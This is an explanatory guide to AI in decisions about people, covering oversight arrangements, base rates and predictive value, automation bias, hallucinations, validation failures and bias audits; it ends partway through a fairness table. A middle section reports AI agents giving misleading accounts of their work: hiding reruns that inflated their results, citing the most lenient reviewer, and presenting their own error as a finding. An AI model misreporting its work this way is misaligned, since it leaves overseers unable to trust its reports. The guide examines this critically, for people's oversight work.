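# Why AI should not be the sole decision-maker, and how to weigh its output with other evidence

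## What it means for AI to advise and for AI to decide

Automated decision-making is the use of a computer system to make a decision about a person that an official, a doctor or a manager would otherwise make, such as whether a claimant gets a benefit, how soon a hospital sees a patient, or who gets a job interview. Some of these systems apply rules that people wrote in advance. Many now use artificial intelligence (AI), usually machine learning, which finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. A large part of the appeal is that these systems can handle many cases. In *How are employers automating their recruitment processes?*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles, more than most recruitment teams could read carefully.

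The same software can advise or decide. Suppose a program gives a job application 34 points out of 100. The program is advising if a manager reads the application, considers the score and makes up her own mind. If everyone who scores below 40 automatically gets a rejection email, the program is the sole decision-maker, because no one with the power to change the result examines the case before the output takes effect. A reviewer is a person who sees the output and has the authority to accept, change or reject it.

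Organisations that worry about machine error usually promise to keep a "human in the loop", someone who supervises or approves what the system does. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the presence of an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. A reviewer can also make things worse by overruling a system that was right. It therefore matters what the reviewer sees and what happens to the case if she does nothing.

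### What the machine produces

The simplest output is a score. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (ADM is automated decision-making) gives the example of an insurer that infers from drivers' social media posts how safely they drive, turns the inference into a risk score and bases the premium on it. A label puts a case in a category, as when a hospital's system sorts arriving patients by urgency. A ranking puts cases in order, but people tend to read more into it than it shows. The candidate in fortieth place may be able to do the job, because the ranking shows only that 39 others scored higher.

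With any of these, a reviewer has one thing to check, but written answers from large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are harder. Mitchell and colleagues note that long text or code often has no single correct answer to compare it with, and that it may contain hallucinations, which are fabricated content that looks factual. A summary of a claimant's file can also be true in every sentence but omit a letter that matters to the claim.

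*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines AI agents as software systems, built around one or more AI models, that operate and take actions in an environment, such as fetching a web page or clicking a button for the user. An agent may take many steps before anyone sees a result, faster than a person can meaningfully review them, including steps a reviewer would have wanted to stop, such as deleting a file or making a payment. Developers choose how much an agent does alone, separately from how capable it is, so a very capable agent can still have to ask before every step. The paper sorts agents by the role left to the user, which runs from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer.

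### Five ways to divide a decision

Engineers have ranked ways of dividing work between people and machines since at least 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale from human control to full automation. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) objects that a single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control, even though a surgical robot, for instance, lets the surgeon cut more precisely. Five arrangements cover most decisions about people. The examples about pay, credit and lateness come from the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance on British data protection law.

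1. The machine decides. A factory's system predicts how productive a worker will be and sets the pay for each shift.
2. The machine decides unless a person objects. A bank's system chooses on the spot whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and no employee looks at the case unless the customer challenges the outcome.
3. The machine screens. Software scores every job applicant, and recruiters see only the applicants who pass.
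4. The machine recommends and a person decides. A clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late; a manager reviews the data and decides whether to issue a warning.
5. A person decides first and then consults the machine. A radiologist records a reading of a scan, looks at the software's reading, and may revise.

The gap between recommending and deciding unless someone objects can look tiny. They are adjacent on the ten-level scale. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it allows the human a limited time to veto. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that the human's role changes in kind at that point. If the reviewer is off sick for a week, cases that need her approval wait, but cases she can only veto go through. A veto provides some oversight where somebody examines each case and chooses to let the decision stand. It provides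 much less at the bank, where a customer has to notice the mistake and may not know that a system made the choice.

When software screens cases before a person sees them, it is the sole decision-maker for the cases it rejects. This is easy to miss because a person makes the final choice among the rest. If 1,000 people apply for ten jobs and the software puts 100 forward, a recruiter may interview all 100 carefully and choose the best ten, but the other 900 have been rejected on a score alone. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns applicants that a score below the threshold may mean rejection before any recruiter can look at their application.

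A machine can decide alone even when a person formally handles every file. A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager whose tool marks candidates red, amber or green. She was trained to review them all, but in practice she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button. Whether a machine decides alone must therefore be judged case by case, and the answer can differ between two applicants for the same job.

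Employers often misjudge whether their own software is making decisions. The ICO's *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment?* reports on 37 employers that the regulator contacted during 2025. Most thought it unlikely that they were making automated decisions in the legal sense, but the regulator concluded that 16 of the 37 probably were. It had picked employers that seemed likely to use such tools, so this proportion can't be applied to employers in general. A form that turns away everyone who lacks the right to work in the UK is different, because people made that decision when they set the rule, and the software doesn't evaluate anyone.

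A recommendation can also become a decision in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had too many clients and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions. A person formally made each decision, but without meaningful human involvement, which means review by someone with the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result.

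Asking the person to decide first takes more effort, since she has to work through the whole case unaided, but it leaves a record of what she thought before she saw the AI's answer. Researchers depend on that record. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experimental papers, and in 20 of them people answered, saw the AI's advice, and then answered again.

### A system that sounds accurate

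The running example is an invented benefits office that receives 10,000 claims, 2% of them fraudulent. Its AI system flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones, so only about 27% of the claims it flags are fraudulent (180 of 670).

Count the claims. There are 200 fraudulent ones, and the system flags 180 of them. There are 9,800 honest ones, and it flags 490 of those. That makes 670 flags, of which 180 are right:

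180 ÷ (180 + 490) = 180 ÷ 670 ≈ 27%

This 27% is the system's positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that have the condition. Nearly three in four flagged claims come from honest claimants.

The 5% is the false-positive rate, the share of cases without the condition that the system flags anyway. People easily misread it as "5% of flags are wrong", but the 490 honest claimants flagged here make up 5% of the honest claims and 73% of the flags. The two percentages differ so much because of the base rate, which is how common fraud is among the claims considered. At a base rate of 2%, honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones 49 to 1, so the system flags more honest claims than fraudulent ones even though it flags only 5% of the honest claims and 90% of the fraudulent ones. If the base rate were 20%, the same system would flag 1,800 fraudulent claims and 400 honest ones, for a positive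 predictive value of 82%. An office therefore can't tell how likely a flag is to be correct if the vendor quotes only the 90% and the 5%.

Overall accuracy is no better as a guide. The system classifies 9,490 of the 10,000 claims correctly, or 94.9%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 98%.

The flags are still useful. A claim picked at random has a 2% chance of being fraudulent, while a flagged claim has a 27% chance, which is an excellent reason to look at it. A flag is 18 times as likely on a fraudulent claim as on an honest one (90% against 5%). A reviewer needs this figure, called the likelihood ratio, to combine the flag with further evidence such as a bank statement.

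How the flags affect people depends on what the office does with them. If the office stops payment on every flag automatically, 490 honest claimants lose their money without anyone reading their files. If an investigator opens each flagged file before anything happens, the system only recommends, and the office reads 670 files when it might otherwise have had to read 10,000. Even then, the system still screens the other 9,330 claims, which the office pays unread, including 20 fraudulent ones.

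Many systems print a confidence next to each answer. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. If the office's system printed "90% likely to be fraudulent" beside each of its 670 flags, it would be badly calibrated, since only 27% of the flagged claims are fraudulent. Printing 27% would fix that, but the investigator still couldn't tell which 180 to pursue. Calibration is worth having, but a system can easily be calibrated without being useful. A program that gave every one of the 10,000 claims a 2% chance of fraud would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help anyone choose which claims to investigate.

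### What people do with the advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it, or to miss what the system did not flag. An investigator shows this bias if she accepts a flag even though the payslips in the file fully explain what was flagged, or if she overlooks an obvious forgery because the system did not flag it.

The bias is a tendency in a person, whereas over-reliance and under-reliance describe what happens in particular cases. Over-reliance means following wrong AI advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct AI advice. Both occur, and concern about over-reliance should not lead to neglect of under-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Such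 totals need careful interpretation because a system that is usually right gives people many more chances to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice.

Using rates deals with that problem. Suppose the benefits office gives one reviewer 200 old claims, chosen because they were hard, whose true status the office already knows. For each one, she answers "fraudulent" or "honest", sees the system's answer, and then answers again.

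| Reviewer's first answer | System's answer | Claims | What her final answer shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | Little, if she keeps it: the two agreed anyway |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | Switching raises her adoption rate; not switching is under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | Keeping it raises her resistance rate; switching is over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | The advice confirmed her mistake |

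The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, among those where she was first wrong and the AI was right. If she switches on 24 of the 40, her rate is 60%. The resistance rate is the share in which she kept her own answer, among those where she was first right and the AI was wrong. If she keeps her answer on 21 of the 30, her rate is 70%. Researchers usually call these rates relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Someone who always copies the AI scores 100% on adoption and 0% on resistance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse, so neither rate means much without the other. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports a person's rate only if that person had at least one case of the relevant kind, so some reviewers don't have both.

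Scoring methods differ on the bottom row. An older method, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, uses only the advice and the final answer. It therefore counts ten instances of over-reliance, even though she would have given the same ten wrong answers without the system.

A person and an AI achieve complementarity when they do better together than the better of the two does alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) states this in terms of error, requiring the team's loss to be smaller than both the human's and the AI's. Alone, the reviewer got 150 of the 200 claims right and the system got 160. Together they get 120 + 24 + 21 = 165, so they achieve complementarity, with 35 errors compared with her 50 and the system's 40. Had she held firm on only 15 of the 30 claims where she was right and the system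 was wrong, instead of 21, the total would have been 159. The system would still have helped her, but the office would have done slightly better using the system alone.

Nobody can measure complementarity while a decision is under way, because that requires knowing the right answer. Complementarity is also purely relative, as Ferrario and colleagues stress, since it compares the accuracy of the reviewer and system together with the accuracy of each alone. If a reviewer is right 40% of the time and a system 45%, they would achieve complementarity by being right 50% of the time together, which is no better than chance on a yes-or-no question.

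## Finding out how the output can be wrong

The investigator at the benefits office knows that about 490 of her 670 flags are on honest people. To find them, she needs to know how the system goes wrong, because a check that exposes one kind of error can miss another. Checking the source a chatbot cites will expose an invented court case, but it won't show that a claimant's letter never reached the file.

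### Facts the system never had

A fraud-detection system uses only the records the office gives it. Suppose a claimant's bank balance rises by £4,000 because her brother repaid a loan. The system receives the balance but not her brother's letter explaining the payment, so it can't distinguish her claim from that of someone hiding wages. A better algorithm couldn't either if it used the same records, and the score doesn't show that evidence is missing.

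Language models have a version of this problem because the text they learned from stops at some date and they don't always look up anything newer. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a test in which Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The answers were usually right. But on 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July, according to a Turkish news report on the findings, TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. Several chatbots quoted £8.86 as the weekly allowance for asylum seekers, which had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. An official could easily copy the old figure into a letter because it is precise and was once correct.

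Missing facts may also explain chatbots' errors in a test about Hungary's 2026 election. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe wrote five fictional voter profiles, one for each party with a national list, and repeatedly asked ChatGPT and Gemini whom each voter should support. Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections* reports that ChatGPT failed to recommend Tisza, an opposition party that had risen quickly after 2024, in 90% of the tests that used a detailed profile of a Tisza voter. When the researchers asked for percentage matches, 96% of the chatbots' responses included a party that wasn't on the ballot. Gaps in the training data would produce this pattern, but the researchers also listed safety filters and trouble with the language as possible causes.

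An AI can leave out facts that are in the files it was given. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave models long office projects built from thousands of emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts. Weaker models missed whole files, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerge only from combining several documents, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. The best model at the time, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. Such omissions are hard to catch by reading the output, because it may look complete.

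A reviewer does better to start by listing the two or three facts that would change the decision, and then to check whether the system received each one and how old its copy was. For a fraud flag, she can ask what innocent explanation would account for it and which document would prove that explanation.

### Conditions that differ from the test

Machine learning picks up whatever patterns separated the past cases, including accidental ones. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) describes pneumonia detectors that learned peculiarities of particular hospitals instead of signs of disease. Programs for spotting COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on incidental features of the images and failed at new hospitals. A program can also make more errors with some groups of patients. Children's wrists have growth plates, areas of cartilage near the ends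 of the bones, and some classifiers trained on patients of mixed ages wrongly flagged many healthy wrists when researchers tested them on children alone.

The remedy is external validation, which means testing a system on cases from somewhere other than where its developers built it. The best-known example concerns a model that hundreds of US hospitals had from the health-records company Epic, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model scored a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported and the 50% expected by chance. At the alert threshold studied, it flagged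 18% of all stays yet caught only a third of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alerts were right, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Epic overhauled the model in 2022. The health news outlet STAT reported that the company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, reduced the model's reliance on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so an alert that follows the order gives her little new information. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the original model did about as well as chance on predictions made before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis. Neither study describes the version Epic sells now, but they show that a hospital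 has to check when a prediction arrives as well as how often it comes true.

Conditions also change while a system stays in one place. If fraud at the benefits office fell from 2% of claims to 1%, the same software would flag 90 fraudulent claims and 495 honest ones, and the share of flags that are right would drop from 27% to 15%. A new application form, a change in the rules or a new type of fraud could make the flags even less reliable by changing the 90% and the 5% themselves.

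A vendor's accuracy figure needs to come with the place, date and population it was measured on. The office should find out whether anyone other than the vendor has tested this version, and then run the version on several hundred of the office's own recent cases with known outcomes.

### Plausible falsehoods

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading language model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper traces such answers to two stages of training.

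In pretraining, developers fit a model to the patterns in a huge body of text. Spelling has patterns, but birthdays don't. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and nothing else in the text helps to choose between them. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a statement with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid, on a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors. They prove that, for a model fresh from pretraining,

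rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes in judging validity − corrections

The corrections are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model is well calibrated. Under these conditions, a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will write false ones, even if every sentence it learned from was true. For facts without a pattern, the proof roughly predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear only once indicates how many others never appeared.

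None of this means that a finished product must invent answers. A program that gave stored answers to a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never invent anything. Post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour, could teach a language model to say "I don't know" more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this.

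Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right expects *p* points from answering and none from abstaining. Guessing pays even at 1% confidence. Now suppose a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence level the examiner picks. The expected score from answering becomes

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

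which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, a slip, since its own formula gives 3.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
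| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 | 0 |

A model that is 60% confident in an answer will score higher on average by guessing under the ordinary rules and by abstaining under the penalty. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests of language models and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Such marking rewards guessing, but this doesn't establish how much of any particular model's invention comes from the scoring, and developers also train models specifically to invent less. The researchers propose that test-setters print the confidence threshold in the instructions. Users can add a similar line to their own questions, though the birthday experiment shows that a model may answer anyway.

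The best-documented errors come from courts. According to *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, the court ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000 after they submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. The count doesn't measure how often models invent cases, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, but it does show that many professionals with a duty to check failed to do so.

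Some falsehoods in AI output come from the web, not the model. Digital Trends recounts that a BBC journalist spent about 20 minutes on a blog post declaring himself the world's finest hot-dog-eating technology reporter, and within a day ChatGPT and two Google services were repeating parts of it. During the 2026 US midterm campaign, three AI tools repeated an unfounded allegation against a Senate candidate from a video clip that was probably AI-altered, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. Here the link works and the page contains the claim, so a user has to open the source, find the claim, and then decide whether she would have believed that source if she had come across it herself.

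### Confidence that does not track correctness

A fluent answer sounds confident whatever its basis. According to TRT Haber, Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the chatbots' tone was the same whether an answer was right, out of date or about something that hadn't happened yet. A precise figure can also mislead. On one day, Gemini answered 12,210 when asked how many people had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. It had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a total of 14,526. The subtraction was correct, but the total ran to 1 August, so the answer included one extra day.

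A printed percentage can be just as uninformative. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, an older model, on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, the model was well calibrated, meaning that its confidence closely matched how often it was right. It was less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the kinds of answers they want. Training that makes a chatbot pleasant to use can therefore make its confidence a worse guide to when a user should doubt it. The only way to check a system's percentages is to collect past answers to which it attached, say, 90%, and count how many were right. Without such a record, there is no basis for giving the figure any weight.

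Asking the same question again is an easy but partial test. When Full Fact asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several models gave the correct year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others, so anyone who asked twice would have had a warning. Even the newest models are not fully consistent. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scored 92.4% on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time. On harder questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions, according to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (International Business Times UK, 2026). A model with an independent 91% chance of success on every attempt would score about the same,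 so a model can do well on a single run and still be inconsistent on many questions.

Running a model several times is better at revealing errors than at confirming that an answer is correct. A model that learned an outdated rate may repeat it five times, and a chatbot's answers can also lean towards a view the user has already expressed.

### A system's account of its own work

Agents add another difficulty because the user often sees only a report of what they did. The research group Epoch AI gave two agents, running on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours each on specialised chips and asked them to invent a better way of training AI models. It compared their results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and that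 Fable's technique produced no improvement.

The agents' write-ups gave a better impression. Both agents had rerun nearly identical experiments, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If twenty people each toss a fair coin ten times, at least one of them will probably get eight or more heads, and reporting only that person's result will make the coin look biased. Transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye don't settle whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion. Either way, the omissions would mislead a user, even though most of the sentences were true.

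Asking an agent to criticise its own work helps only partly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents wrote two papers on questions from unpublished research, and the human researchers who had worked on those questions reviewed and rejected both. The agents' own reviews had found many of the same faults, including unclear writing and thinly justified training data, but the agents mostly failed to fix them. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, they also gave the most weight to the most lenient of several automated reviewing tools and cited it in their final reports. The faults an agent lists in its own work may therefore be worth reading even when its overall verdict isn't.

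Sometimes a report is wrong because the agent misread its own mistake. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment for Epoch AI in which GPT-6 Astra set a response length limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. The agent then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

These are a few difficult research projects, so they can't show how often an agent at a benefits office would misreport a routine check. But they do suggest that an agent's summary is weak evidence of the work it describes. If an agent reports that it compared every payslip with the bank statements, the investigator should check the log of files it opened and redo one or two comparisons herself. She should also ask how many attempts it made and what happened in any it left out of the report.

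### How often current systems are wrong

Current models outperform experts on many well-defined tasks, and Hong and colleagues note that the list of tests on which they beat people keeps growing. Epoch AI has partly automated the drawing of basic charts because Claude Fable 5.1 usually gets them right the first time. Models do less well on broader assignments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newer ones in the title, on Epoch's own work, such as planning research and designing graphics. The two best models met 65% of the requirements, but none of the six met the standard for employees, and every task would have been sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

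Factual answers to the public vary at least as much. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on voters' questions in October 2026, and NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) published the results. The table compares these results with those of two other election tests from the same year, by the start-up Forum AI and the British think tank Demos.

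| Reported by | What the testers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| NPR | Wrong or outdated answers about how to vote | 13.9% |
| NPR | Answers about how to vote with an error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| NPR | Answers to any election question with a clear factual error | 5.1% |
| AFP | Answers to US election questions with at least one factual error (Forum AI) | Almost 40% |
| Digital Trends | Answers about Scotland's election with factual errors (Demos) | 34.1% |

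The 5.1% and the 40% both describe chatbots answering questions about the US midterms. The testers used different questions, different models and probably different definitions of an error, so neither number is a general error rate for chatbots. Even within one test, the choice of chatbot mattered more than the question. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because the testers partly used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared that interface with the ordinary website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers.

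Low rates need the same scrutiny. Voss reports a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon on factual questions, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of them correctly. Before relying on this rate, a user has to find out whether it is a percentage of all questions or only of those the model did not answer correctly.

How serious an error is also matters. In NPR's example, Claude gave Michigan voter registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. A voter who believed them could have lost the chance to register, whereas a deadline a week too early would only have made her hurry.

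A system with high average accuracy can still be unreliable on some kinds of question. Suppose a chatbot for benefits staff answers 900 routine questions with 99% accuracy and 100 unusual ones with 60% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is 95.1%, but an official with an unusual question still faces a 40% chance of a wrong answer, which she couldn't tell from the overall figure. Real systems are just as uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a model's training but only 25% of tasks that involve writing the code that runs finished models.

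Breaking the average into finer categories helps only up to a point, because even a well-calibrated probability doesn't show which cases are the exceptions. Toma and Yusupov accept that a pneumonia detector can give a patient an individual probability, such as 87%, but object that a diagnosis demands certainty. That standard is too high, since doctors are rarely certain either, and an accurate 87% is valuable. But to identify the patients with that score who don't have pneumonia, the doctor needs information the score doesn't already reflect, such as a further test or a symptom the patient mentions during the appointment.

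### What to find out before using a system

Most of these facts have to come from the vendor or from a trial on the office's own cases. If the vendor won't supply a fact, the office should treat it as unknown and not assume the answer is favorable.

- What exactly the system predicts, since an accurate prediction of a stand-in (arrests in place of crimes, say) can still mislead.
- Which records it receives, how recent they are, and which decisive facts it never sees.
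- Who tested this version, where, when and on what kinds of people, and how it did on the office's own recent cases.
- How many false alarms and missed cases to expect at the threshold the office will use, with separate figures for routine and unusual cases.
- How often answers at each level of stated confidence turned out to be right, and how often repeated runs agree.
- Whether it can decline to answer, and who handles the case when it does.
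- What logs exist apart from the system's own summary.
- How the office will learn that the vendor has changed the model.

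## Checking whether the output is unfair to some groups

An overall error rate can also hide unfairness to a group. Suppose 300 of the benefits office's 10,000 claims come from self-employed people, and 294 of those are honest. If the system flags 10% of these honest claims instead of 5%, it makes about 15 extra mistakes. The overall false-positive rate rises only from 5% to 5.15%, so someone watching only that figure wouldn't notice that the system wrongly flags self-employed people twice as often as everyone else.

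### Where the bias comes from

A system has little data to learn from when a group is small. At a base rate of 2%, those 300 claims include six fraudulent ones, too few for the system to learn how a self-employed person committing fraud differs from an honest plumber who had a good month. Developers who tune a system to minimize total errors also gain very little by fixing 15 of them.

Bias can also come from what the developers chose to predict. A well-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared its scores with the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The algorithm was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted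 their medical costs. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because Black patients had poorer access to care. An accurate forecast of costs therefore understated how ill they were. At the score where patients were automatically put forward for extra care, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients (4.8 against 3.8). If equally ill patients had received equal scores, the Black share of the group put forward automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

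The algorithm did not use race, and it would have passed a check on costs, because Black and White patients with the same score later had similar costs. Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new versions on different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The trade publication HealthExec reported that retraining on a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

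An AI can repeat the bias in past human decisions when developers treat those decisions as the right answers. If investigators mainly checked claims from one district, the records will show most of the fraud there, and a system trained on those records will send investigators back to the same district. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, suspect a similar problem at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose AI recommends too few women. The AI may have learned from choices recruiters made when they could still see candidates' names and photographs.

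Deleting the sensitive fields doesn't solve this, because harmless-looking data can reveal the same information. A postcode may indicate ethnicity, and a gap in employment may indicate motherhood. Kaya and Bogers could infer gender from first names for 94.5% of the people in their test data, and they were almost always right.

### What audits of language models have found

The standard test of a hiring system uses pairs of applications that are identical except for the candidate's name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 language models 24,024 such pairs, based on about 6,000 real US adverts for entry-level jobs. One candidate in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name, and the model had to answer yes or no to offering a phone interview.

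The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, chose White names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training overcorrected the bias in the original training text. Bias in either direction is unfair to the applicants it disadvantages.

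*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) supports the opposite conclusion. This audit varied the wording of job adverts for six models that anyone can download. "Agentic" wording, which stresses traits such as assertiveness, lowered women's scores, and wording with coded hints of exclusion lowered the scores of non-White candidates. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every comparison goes the same way, the effect was 0.31 for women and 0.65 to 0.76 for non-White candidates. Both results can be correct, because the main trigger in this audit was an explicit label stating the candidate's group, whereas Gao and colleagues used only names. An employer therefore has to test a model with its own adverts, instructions and application forms.

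Medical audits work in much the same way. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each, with the clinical facts unchanged. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other patients, and advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that one, Qwen, estimated lower pain medication needs for women. A doctor who sees one patient and one recommendation cannot notice such a pattern.

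These audits were experiments, but there is also evidence from hiring algorithms in use. One study followed 3.4 million people (Stanford HAI, 2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reports that more than a quarter of Black jobseekers' applications went to positions where the algorithm's results were uneven enough to trigger federal discrimination scrutiny. Uneven results are a reason to investigate, but they do not by themselves prove unlawful discrimination, which the applicants suing in Mobley v. Workday allege.

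### Why "unbiased" has several meanings

People can agree on all the numbers and still disagree about whether a system is fair. This happened with COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely US defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that defendants with a high-risk score reoffended about equally often in both groups. Other researchers defended the tool by arguing that any given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups.

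These findings don't contradict one another. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connects them with a formula:

false-positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − miss rate)

Here *p* is the base rate, PPV is the positive predictive value, and the miss rate is the share of true cases the system fails to flag. The formula follows from counting cases. For example, a system might have a PPV of 60% and a miss rate of 30% in each of two groups of 1,000 claimants, with fraud more common in one group than in the other.

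| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims (base rate) | 300 (30%) | 100 (10%) |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 210 | 70 |
| Honest claims flagged | 140 | 47 |
| Flags that are right (PPV) | 210 of 350 (60%) | 70 of 117 (60%) |
| False-positive rate | 140 of 700 (20%) | 47 of 900 (5.2%) |

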